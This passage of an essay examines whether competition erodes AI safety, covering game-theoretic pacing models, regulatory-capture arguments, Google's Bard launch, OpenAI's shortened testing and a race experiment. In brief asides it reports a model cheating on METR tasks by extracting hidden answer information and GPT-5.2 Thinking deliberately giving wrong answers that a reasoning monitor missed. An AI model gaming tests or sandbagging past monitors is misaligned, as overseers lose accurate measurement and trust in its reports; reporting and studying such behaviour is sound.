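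Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting an outside evaluator such as METR track their unreleased models. Some access of this kind already exists. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security. This access is still far from giving Anthropic's rivals an up-to-date picture of what it has built.

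*Racing to Ruin*, a separate paper by Fudenberg and Koh from July 2026, starts from remarks that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made that January. Both said they would favour a pause if their competitors paused too. In the paper's model, a firm that stops can't restart, and the danger comes from developing technology, not from using what already exists. If each firm sees at once when its rival stops, neither goes beyond the point where the risk outweighs the gain from extending its lead over a stopped rival. If firms find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would lose ground while its rival carried on unaware.

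In *Racing to Ruin*, better monitoring doesn't always help. Each firm may suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. When trust is moderate, faster news can lead each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped, when both would otherwise have stopped immediately. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when monitoring is faster still.

### How much danger firms have to see

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that firms know how dangerous their technology is. Real firms have to guess, and one that thinks the risk is below the lower cutoff will race even if it is wrong. The firms in the model also respond only to risks to their own profits, so the risk of a disaster that killed many people but left both firms in business would not slow them down. Fudenberg and Koh note, however, that firms that cared about harm to others would find pacing easier to sustain.

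Karnofsky expects a long period in which nobody can make a good case that the risks are low or a persuasive case that they are high. A developer that already believes in the danger may hold back then, but it will struggle to convince a sceptical rival. He also thinks that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. Fudenberg and Koh's model has only two firms, so it leaves out a third that thinks the danger is exaggerated and is close enough to take the lead.

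### Whether market power would help

If restraint is easier for a few profitable firms, some market power might seem good for safety. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that some market power may be good for innovation, which is a different claim. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who found that firms innovate most when they face enough competition to keep them working but not so much that they can't profit from their inventions.

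Goldstein and Salib think the AI industry may already be near that point. About four firms compete to build the most capable models, and they would earn high profits by succeeding. Those profits would not last, because other firms offer models almost as good within about six months, at much lower cost. OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, its leading 2023 model, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million, excluding research costs, to train a better one in late 2024. Goldstein and Salib think doing nothing might be the best response for now, even if AI did become a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several.

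They treat the risk of human extinction separately from market power, so any lesson for safety is an inference from their argument. The hopeful inference is that profitable firms can afford more tests and have more to lose, and that a few firms can watch one another more easily than many can.

Fudenberg and Koh's models complicate this. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, larger profits alone don't favour restraint, because doubling a firm's profits doubles the value of both racing and pacing. The firm's choice depends instead on how much the next advance would add relative to what it already earns. *Racing to Ruin* gives an example where better technology lowers costs. Firms in a larger market stop sooner in that example, because they already earn good margins and have proportionally less to gain from continuing.

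Market power should therefore make a firm more cautious when its profits are secure, and hastier when they depend on having the best model. The profits that Goldstein and Salib describe are mostly insecure, since they go to whoever is ahead and last only until others catch up. If followers really are about six months behind, leaders that pause have about six months before firms that made no commitments catch up. An incumbent with a large, safe income from another business is more likely to show restraint, at least until a rival's AI threatens that income too.

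### What should happen if this view is right

If revenue and reputation make firms careful, a company should test more as it gains customers. OpenAI should then have been more cautious in 2025, with hundreds of millions of users, than when it launched ChatGPT in 2022. Firms with large incomes from other products should also keep up their testing better than start-ups under the same pressure from a rival. After a public failure, firms should test more for the kind of harm customers noticed but hardly change their testing for dangers customers can't see.

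If firms compete on safety, a developer that adopts a strict safeguard should keep or gain customers, and its rivals should adopt similar safeguards before any law requires them to. The same competition should lead firms to advertise that they have kept a safeguard when a rival drops it.

If Fudenberg and Koh's model fits the AI industry, we should expect joint restraint to start with the leading developer, after evidence of danger that its main rivals also accept. We should also expect restraint to last longer where outsiders can inspect unreleased models. If leaders kept racing despite such evidence and good monitoring, the model would be a poor guide to the industry.

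The spread of safety frameworks is weak evidence for this view over the view that competition erodes safety, because a firm that is cutting back on safety to compete can still publish a framework. If several firms kept an expensive safeguard while losing customers to a less careful rival, that would be much stronger evidence.

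## The case that incumbents use safety rules to protect themselves

A law that protects careful firms from careless rivals can also push out firms that can't afford to comply. Some critics think incumbents support safety rules for this reason, even if they appear to be protecting the public. A challenger is less of a threat when it has to pay for audits, licences and lawyers.

Economists call it regulatory capture when firms shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. The idea is much older than the AI industry.

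### What an industry wants from the state

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. An industry can seek four main kinds of help: money, control over who may enter the market, action against substitute products, and price-fixing. Money attracts newcomers who then share it, which Stigler thought was why American oil refiners had sought import quotas instead of cash. Control over entry keeps newcomers out. When he wrote, the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a new major airline start since 1938.

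His study of trucks comes closest to the AI case, because it concerns incumbents facing a new technology. By 1930 trucks carried about 4% of freight between American cities, and the railways fought back partly through state limits on truck weight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway.

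Weight limits also had a legitimate purpose, since heavy trucks damage roads. Stigler compared the states and found stricter limits where railways carried freight over shorter distances and so faced the greatest threat from trucks. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where roads were better. Together these factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The limits apparently reflected the interests of both railways and farmers, and probably the quality of the roads too.

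According to ProMarket (2021), the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Stigler took from the economist Mancur Olson the idea that compact groups organize more easily than scattered ones. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers $5 each a year and earns three firms $100 million each. The customers lose more in total, but few will write to a legislator over $5, while each firm can afford a team of lobbyists.

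Stigler probably claimed too much. Another essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the five core weaknesses of his article. He accepted that some regulation, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, hurts the industry it covers, but he considered such cases exceptional.

### Raising rivals' costs

Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* how a firm can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive. A large firm that sells at a loss to drive out a small one loses money faster than the small firm does. Raising the rival's costs, by contrast, can be profitable immediately, even if the rival survives. They observed that a mandatory product standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

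Their model has one dominant firm and many small rivals. Suppose a rule raises the rivals' cost of serving one more customer by M, and the dominant firm's average cost per customer by A. If the rule leaves demand unchanged, the dominant firm is sure to gain when:

A < M / (1 + e / ((1 − s) × f))

Here s is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, customers buy e% less and rivals supply f% more. The right-hand side is how much the price rises if the dominant firm keeps its output the same.

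For example, suppose the dominant firm has half the market, e is 0.5 and f is 2. If the rule costs rivals $12 per extra customer, the price rises by $8, so the dominant firm gains even if the rule costs it $7 per customer. But if customers leave more readily, so that e is 3, the price rises by only $3 and the same rule could easily lose the firm money. An incumbent therefore gains less from a rule if its customers can switch to products the rule doesn't cover. In AI, these include open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

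A flat fee, by contrast, doesn't raise the cost of serving one more customer, so in this model a rival that stays in business charges the same price as before. The fee helps the incumbent only if it drives rivals out or keeps new ones from starting. Salop and Scheffman mention this possibility, but Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the early theory dealt mainly with costs that vary with output. Many of the costs of AI safety rules, such as audits and written safety frameworks, are closer to flat fees.

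### A $20 million audit

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to pay $20 million for a yearly safety audit. An incumbent with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.2% of it on the audit. A start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend 40%, which could easily put it out of business. Legislators can prevent this by exempting firms with revenue below, say, $500 million.

| Firm's yearly revenue | Cost if every firm pays | Cost with the exemption |
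|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| $600 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| $50 million | 40% | 0% |

The exemption gives the start-up a slight advantage over the incumbent, but a problem remains at the threshold. A firm with a 10% profit margin before the audit cost earns about $50 million just below the threshold and $30 million just above it. It would have to grow to about $700 million in revenue to earn $50 million again. Some firms may stay small to avoid the audit, or sell themselves to a larger company that already pays for one. Legislators could reduce this problem by phasing in the cost.

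A rule with a computing threshold applies only to firms that use more than a set amount of computing power to train a model. It exempts a small company that builds products on other firms' models, but it can apply to a start-up with little revenue and rich investors. If the start-up in the example had raised $2 billion and trained a very large model, it would owe 40% of its revenue but only 1% of the money it had raised. Measuring the burden against revenue can therefore exaggerate it for young AI firms.

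Exempting small firms also leaves some models untested, and a threshold based on training costs can quickly go out of date. By Goldstein and Salib's figures, a $50 million threshold would have covered GPT-4 but exempted a better model that DeepSeek reported training for about a tenth of that amount.

Large firms may have influenced a law even if it exempts small firms. Stigler expected small firms to have more influence over political decisions than over the market. Under the original oil import quotas, for instance, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest 3.8%.

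### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral campaigners and self-interested businesses can support the same rule. His example was laws banning Sunday alcohol sales in parts of the United States. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited because the legal shops closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the bans, and the bootleggers had money to help those politicians.

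The two groups don't need to meet, and the Baptists can be sincere, but the two may care about different parts of the law. A safety campaigner wants somebody to test dangerous models, while an incumbent may care more about whether its rivals can afford the tests. The incumbent can hire experts to negotiate the details of the testing requirements long after the public has lost interest.

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied Yandle's idea to AI in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists sincerely believed that AI was dangerous, while the bootleggers were executives who stood to make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software. He wanted large AI companies to be free to build as fast as they could, but not to form a government-protected cartel.

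In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) called bad government policies "the #1 threat to Little Tech", their name for technology start-ups. In a July 2026 podcast about the growing push to restrict open-source models, Horowitz argued that these models are critical for security, innovation and competition (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026). He also discussed what would happen if a handful of frontier developers came to dominate AI.

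### An agreement to stop competing

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and campaigner against technology monopolies, reached a similar conclusion from the left. In *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses* (2026), he argues that AI companies want to escape competition because customers can switch chatbots very easily. He compares the companies to railways that finish a line, find that a rival has opened a faster one beside it, and have to start building again before they have earned back their money.

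The companies could escape by agreeing not to compete. But according to Doctorow, antitrust law forbids such an agreement, and customers could switch to Chinese open-weight models, which he says are only four months behind. A government that accepted "superintelligence" as a threat to humanity could remove both obstacles by exempting the companies from antitrust law and banning their open-weight rivals. Both measures fit Stigler's list. Coordinated restraint has much the same effect as price-fixing, and a ban on open models would suppress a substitute, as the butter industry wanted to do with margarine.

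Doctorow supports his suspicion with cases in which large technology companies colluded, including a secret agreement not to recruit one another's engineers. These cases show that such companies sometimes collude, but not that those asking for a slowdown are doing so. He also says a government that accepted the danger would have to grant the exemption. But the US government dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

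Whether a slowdown would protect the leading company depends on its terms. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive called for a slowdown. An agreement that slowed every company equally would preserve Anthropic's lead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader loses its lead because it waits while its rival catches up.

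Andreessen, Horowitz and Doctorow fear that large companies will use the state against smaller ones, but they disagree about what to do. Andreessen and Horowitz want governments to impose fewer burdens on start-ups. Doctorow argues on his blog, Pluralistic (2025), that regulatory capture is not a reason to abolish regulation. He wants governments to stop monopolies from becoming more powerful than the state.

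Some politicians and investors share this suspicion too. US Vice President JD Vance suggested in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* reports a similar warning from Joe Lonsdale, an Anthropic investor who fears that the safety rules Anthropic and OpenAI support could leave a few firms in control of the market. Because he might profit if that happened, his warning is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

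Critics often fail to distinguish three claims: that incumbents have selfish motives, that safety rules keep new firms out, and that the rules don't make AI safer. Any one of these can be true when the others are false.

### Are incumbents' motives selfish?

Many incumbents oppose the rules they are said to want. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed a prominent California safety bill in 2024. People who suspect regulatory capture can reply that incumbents support rules that suit them and fight the rest. That may well be true, but it is hard to test if both support and opposition count as evidence of capture.

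Salop and Scheffman's model suggests a better test. A selfish incumbent should support rules that are much more expensive for its rivals than for itself, and oppose rules that fall mainly on the largest firms. It should also resist changes that keep the safety tests but remove the burden on rivals. If the law in the example charged each firm 0.2% of its revenue and the government paid the rest, the start-up would pay $100,000 for the same audit. An incumbent that wanted only safer AI would have little reason to object.

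Internal documents would be more direct evidence, especially if they showed staff choosing a rule for its effect on competitors. If incumbents kept supporting expensive rules that applied only to them, selfishness would be a weaker explanation, though they might still be trying to prevent stricter ones.

Opposing regulation can be just as self-serving. Andreessen Horowitz invests in start-ups that safety rules might burden, and Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, points out that the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen has sat on Meta's board for years. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how large AI companies capture regulation and found that "regulation stifles innovation" was among the arguments people used most often to justify capture, so companies can capture policy by blocking rules as well as by helping to write them.

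People in the industry may also mean what they say. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) says he signed a petition for pacing because he agreed with it, and he believes that everyone he knows who signed it is sincere. He is well placed to judge his acquaintances, but less able to judge their employers' lobbying. In Yandle's scheme, a self-interested company needs sincere supporters.

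An executive's sincerity doesn't settle who should make the rules either. Karpf is willing to accept that Anthropic's chief executive is genuinely worried, but still asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" but still propose a way to structure safety talks, so they evidently think such talks can be useful even if the companies want them for selfish reasons.

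### Do the rules keep new firms out?

A safety rule can make it harder for new firms to enter the market even if its supporters meant well. The best evidence of this would be a fall in the number of new developers after a rule took effect, compared with places without one. Other signs would be investors turning down start-ups because of compliance costs, or firms clustering just below the threshold at which a rule applies.

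The economist Sam Peltzman points out that the Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010, which aimed to make American banks safer, had high administrative costs and led many smaller banks to close (Conversable Economist, *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022).

A $20 million audit might ruin a company that trains small models but hardly affect one that already spends billions on training. The number of AI developers could also fall for reasons unrelated to regulation, such as the rising cost of chips, so to show that a rule protects incumbents, critics need to show that it stops firms that could otherwise have competed.

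### Do the rules make AI safer?

A rule can favour incumbents and still prevent a lot of harm. Peltzman's other example is the requirement that drug companies prove their products safe and effective. Large companies can afford the trials far more easily than small ones, but few people would abolish the requirement for that reason.

Suppose the audit law drives out several developers, which costs customers an extra $1 billion a year. If the law also cuts the yearly chance of a $300 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%, it reduces expected losses by $1.5 billion a year, more than it costs customers. If the audits are just paperwork and the chance stays at 1%, customers pay the extra $1 billion a year only to protect the incumbents from competition.

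In Salop and Scheffman's model, customers can also gain directly from a measure that raises prices if it makes the product more valuable to them. A reliable safety standard could do this by giving hospitals or banks the confidence to use AI they would otherwise avoid.

The benefit of a safety rule depends partly on how dangerous AI is, which can't be settled by the critics' economic arguments. In Pluralistic's *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, Doctorow describes worrying about intelligent AI as "at best a distraction". If he is right, a rule aimed at that danger has little benefit to offset its drawbacks. But a review of his latest book, *Doctorow's Reverse Centaur belongs inside AI safety*, objects that he treats the companies' self-interest as evidence that catastrophic risk is imaginary. Companies can profit from real dangers as well as from ones they exaggerate.

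To show that the rules fail to improve safety, critics would need evidence about the tests. They could show that auditors rarely find dangers the developer had missed, or that developers release models unchanged when auditors do find them. They could also show that models covered by the rules cause as much harm as similar models that aren't covered. If auditors regularly caught serious flaws that developers then fixed, the rules would be making AI safer, even if incumbents had lobbied for the rules in order to keep rivals out.

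## Do overtaken firms release AI with less testing?

If competition erodes safety, a firm that loses its lead is likely to test its next models less. Google in 2022 and OpenAI in 2025 are the obvious cases, because each declared a "code red" after a rival's success. The evidence that Google tested less is fairly strong, because its leaders accepted lower standards to launch sooner. There is much less evidence that OpenAI cut tests during its code red, although eight months earlier people familiar with its testing had accused it of cutting them.

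### What a launch date can show

Outsiders can't tell from an early launch alone whether a firm cut its safety testing. Suppose a firm finishes a model on 1 November, needs four weeks to test it and plans to launch on 20 December, after a marketing campaign. If a rival's success makes the firm launch on 11 December instead, it loses nine days of marketing but no testing. If the tests take six weeks, they would end on 13 December, so the earlier launch cuts them short by two days.

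Firms can also test faster without testing less, for example by bringing in staff from other projects. A model that differs little from its predecessor needs less new testing. Evaluators can also do part of the work for the next model in advance. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it tried to cover the abilities that OpenAI might reach over the following six months.

Better evidence would be that the firm dropped a planned test, lowered a pass mark or overruled a warning. Even then, it might have done the same without a rival.

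### Google before and after ChatGPT

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Bloomberg, in Insurance Journal, 2023) draws on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former Google workers. Before ChatGPT, the workers said, Google was wary of building generative AI into search and its other main products. Even its own engineers could find it hard to get access to its most advanced models. Product staff tended to attribute Google's slowness to market to its public commitment to ethics.

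This caution had limits. Google had pushed out the two leaders of its ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, by February 2021, after a dispute over research. Two employees said that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary outside a few areas, such as cloud. ChatGPT therefore did not cause all of the weakness that Bloomberg described.

In December 2022 Google's leaders declared the code red and became willing to take more risks. Employees said the leaders thought the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an "experiment". That month Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, told the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles that it might have to compromise to speed up launches. Google scores products on several measures of readiness, and child safety still required a score of 100%. Gennai suggested that 80% or 85% might be enough for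 fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

Bard was Google's answer to ChatGPT. In February 2023 a Google employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message. One employee who tried Bard before its launch wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. Another thought its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death.

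In March, members of Gennai's team said in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter said Gennai overruled them. Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterward and called it an experiment.

Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders in product, research and business. They approved a limited experimental launch with better guardrails and suitable disclaimers. A Google spokesperson said responsible AI remained a top priority and the company was still investing in the teams working on it. The responsible AI team had lost at least three people in layoffs that January.

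People who dislike a decision are more likely to talk to reporters about it. Some people at Google thought that the company had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. But Gennai and her critics agree that the leaders knew about the reviewers' concerns and launched Bard anyway. Google did test Bard, so the case is mainly about how bad the results had to be to stop a launch. Some employees also worried that the new pace left too little time to study potential harms.

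It is less clear how much sooner Google launched because of ChatGPT. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in a 2025 interview that Goldman quotes that in a different world Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line". He also said that in 2022 the chatbot "still had a lot of issues". Bard opened less than four months after ChatGPT, so if Pichai meant a few months after ChatGPT's launch, ChatGPT may have changed Google's standards more than its launch date. But he was defending his own company's record nearly three years later.

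### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes this to eight people familiar with the matter. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers of the newer o3 had days. People involved in the tests described them as less thorough and short of resources, and said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with competitors such as Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI.

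The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had promised a kind of test but run it only on older, less capable models. In these tests, specialists give a model extra training on a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, to find out how much the model could help someone who wanted to misuse it. According to the newspaper, OpenAI had also tested checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before training is complete, instead of the final versions it released. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

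OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automated tests had made its work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

METR's experience supports part of the complaint. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT-4.5 one week before OpenAI released the model. It later described its test of o3 as "conducted in a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR tried o3 only with simple supporting software and expected that more effort could bring out higher performance. Underestimating a model's abilities can make it look safer than it is.

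Automation might explain why testing took days instead of months, but it wouldn't explain why testers found it less thorough, or why OpenAI skipped the tests that involved extra training. So the reports are decent evidence that OpenAI reduced its testing. They are weaker evidence about overtaken firms, because OpenAI had close competitors in April 2025 but had not clearly fallen behind them. The reports fit at least as well with the argument that a close race makes leaders cut their tests.

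Outside access to OpenAI's models had improved by June 2026. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final version of the model, its unedited step-by-step reasoning and information about incidents inside the company. METR thought OpenAI's willingness to disclose such incidents was a good sign about its safety practices. But OpenAI reviewed METR's post before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

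Giving testers better access than before didn't produce a clear measurement either. METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

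### Missing and late safety reports

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card, although it claimed that the model led common benchmarks by "meaningful margins". Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics said the omission broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024.

*Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, records that Google then published a model card on 16 April that didn't mention outside testers. Google added a reference to them on 28 April, but didn't name them. A longer report apparently followed in late June, according to Fortune (2025), which covered a complaint by British lawmakers that August. The lawmakers called the delay a "failure to honour" Google's commitments, and asked the company to set a timetable for future reports.

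Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments. It said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, go through rigorous safety checks, some of them by the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers. But according to Google, the institute received Gemini 2.5 only after its release, so the institute's checks couldn't have stopped the launch.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card and apparently had no plans to publish one. AllSides (2025) reported that a spokesperson said the model was "not a frontier model". SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, then found that GPT-4.1 was three times more likely than its predecessor to bypass safeguards and allow deliberate misuse, according to CyberScoop. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding flaws, but its result shows a problem with OpenAI's reasoning, because a model that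 is not at the frontier can still have weaker safeguards than the model it replaces.

In May, OpenAI opened a website for its safety test results and promised to publish them more often, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*. OpenAI still maintained that GPT-4.1 didn't need the safety reports it publishes for frontier models.

A late or missing card shows that a firm disclosed less, but the firm may have tested just as much. Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. Neither case clearly shows that being overtaken led a firm to disclose less. Google was behind OpenAI in chatbot users, but the model it released without a card was one it presented as the best available. OpenAI released a model without a card that it didn't consider among its most advanced. Competition may have contributed to both decisions, but neither followed a specific setback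 as closely as Bard followed ChatGPT.

### OpenAI's code red

Google released Gemini 3 in mid-November 2025 and put it into search and many of its other products the same day. Google's Gemini chatbot had reached 650 million monthly users in October, while OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT. On 1 December Sam Altman told his staff in a memo that it was "a critical time for ChatGPT", Goldman reported. He promised a new model the following week and said it had beaten Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests.

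In the memo, Altman called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own), according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). He also paused work on OpenAI's video app, Sora 2, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Keegan summarizes in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini*. None of these projects was safety testing. If the staff who worked on them moved to ChatGPT, OpenAI could have finished its model sooner without taking anyone off safety work.

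OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1. Briefly's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week* reports that, according to The Verge's sources, OpenAI had planned the launch for later in December and moved it forward because of pressure from competitors. Some employees reportedly asked for a delay, according to *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, but the reason given was that they wanted more time to improve the model.

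Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, denied that the company had rushed the release. She said the code red helped but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that selected customers had been trying the model for several weeks, which would mean that OpenAI had finished it before Altman's memo. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said in an interview that the code red was a common business practice, "a way of forcing company focus" (Nolan, 2025, *Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*).

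These statements don't fully contradict The Verge's sources, because OpenAI could have spent months building GPT-5.2 and still moved the launch forward by a week or two. The customer trials don't show how thoroughly OpenAI checked the model for dangers, because they tested only whether it was useful.

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on launch day, is more informative and covers a wide range of tests. OpenAI checked how often the model gave forbidden answers, invented facts, deceived users and gave in to attempts to trick it. It also tested skills relevant to biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. One outside organization, Irregular, tested the model's hacking skills, and another, Apollo Research, looked for signs that it would secretly work against its developers. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of causing a catastrophe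 this way.

OpenAI based its conclusions about cyberattacks and automated AI research on final checkpoints, which addresses one of the April complaints for those two areas. It also measured deception on large samples of real users' conversations from before the release and found a rate of 1.6%, much lower than for GPT-5.1.

OpenAI also admitted that GPT-5.2 Instant, the faster version, resisted attempts to trick it less well than GPT-5.1 Instant. It blamed some of the difference on grading errors and said it would investigate the rest for future updates. GPT-5.2 Instant also refused fewer requests for sexual text, so OpenAI added other safeguards in ChatGPT. The company therefore launched the model with at least one weakness it knew about and hadn't fully explained. More time might have helped, but firms also launch imperfect models when they aren't under pressure from rivals.

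In April 2026, after people had been using GPT-5.2 for more than four months, OpenAI published results from tests of whether a monitor can detect bad behaviour by reading the model's reasoning. GPT-5.2 Thinking, the slower version, was somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking. In some cases the monitor missed that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deliberately giving wrong answers. OpenAI attributes the test methods to research from 2025 and 2026, so the delay doesn't show that it skipped an established test to beat Google.

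*GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, an independent review, found no major safety concerns, although one of its sections is headed "Rush Job". Both judgments could be right. The card lists what OpenAI tested, but not how long each test took or which tests it had planned. The code red probably brought the launch forward a little, but there is no good evidence that OpenAI dropped a safety test to launch sooner.

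### Safe and unsafe choices in a race game

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han studied a simplified race in which they could observe every choice. They paired volunteers who each played a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps.

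In each round, each player earned 1 if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback and lose all its earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback. A player who lost the race faced no such risk.

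The prize was much larger than the payments for each round, so getting half a step ahead was worth a lot. The table gives average earnings in a nine-round race, the expected length.

| Maximum risk | Each player, if both always choose Safe | Each player, if both always choose Unsafe | A player who chooses Unsafe once against a Safe rival | That player's rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 9 |
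| 60% | 59 | 27 | 103 | 9 |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 99 | 9 |

At the two higher risk levels, both players do far better if they always choose Safe than if they always choose Unsafe. But a single Unsafe choice can win the race, and a rival who doesn't respond loses almost everything. Two firms face similar incentives when both would prefer to wait but each is afraid of being the only one that does.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main predictions, meaning they recorded them before collecting data so that they couldn't choose predictions to fit the results. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players who took bigger gambles in a separate task to behave differently in the race. The data supported neither prediction. Among the 338 participants in the main analysis, the average share of Unsafe choices was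 56% at both risk levels. The researchers later added a version with a 10% maximum risk, in which the share was 64%.

They also found, in 2,888 choices made from the second round onward, that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who had just chosen Safe and was in an average race position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after a rival's Unsafe choice (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). A 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, for example, would become 65%.

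Falling behind was clearly associated with more Unsafe choices in only one of the four possible situations, which are defined by what the two players had just chosen. If both had just chosen Safe, each step that a player was behind raised its odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (p = 0.048). If a player had just chosen Unsafe and its rival Safe, the estimated effect reversed, and being further ahead made another Unsafe choice more likely. If only the rival had just chosen Unsafe, position made little difference.

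Both findings also depend on how the data are analyzed. The effect of falling behind is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out what players did in the first round. In the type of analysis that the researchers had preregistered, the p-values for the rival's last choice (0.057) and race position (0.064) are both just above the usual significance cutoff of 0.05. The experiment moderately supports the idea that people copy a rival's risky choice, and gives weaker support to the claim in the paper's title.

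A simulation by Fernández Domingos and Han helps explain why copying might be sensible. They let four strategies compete, with the more successful ones spreading. When selection was strong, always choosing Unsafe did best at a maximum risk of 10%. Starting with Unsafe and then copying the rival did best at 60%, and starting with Safe and then copying did best at 90%. The simulation matched the volunteers' behaviour best when selection was weak and choices were noisy, so it is a better guide to the incentives than to individual players' thinking.

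These results are limited evidence about AI companies. Every player had a rival, so the experiment can't show that competition makes people less careful. The players also started in equal positions, so none was an incumbent with an existing business to protect. They saw each other's Safe and Unsafe choices after every round, while companies can rarely see how much their rivals test. An Unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, not the public.

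Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that their findings are associations and don't prove that one choice caused the next. The experiment makes it more plausible that unsafe behaviour could spread between competitors even if none of them is unusually fond of risk, but we can't infer from it how often this happens at Google or OpenAI.

### Products and models that firms held back

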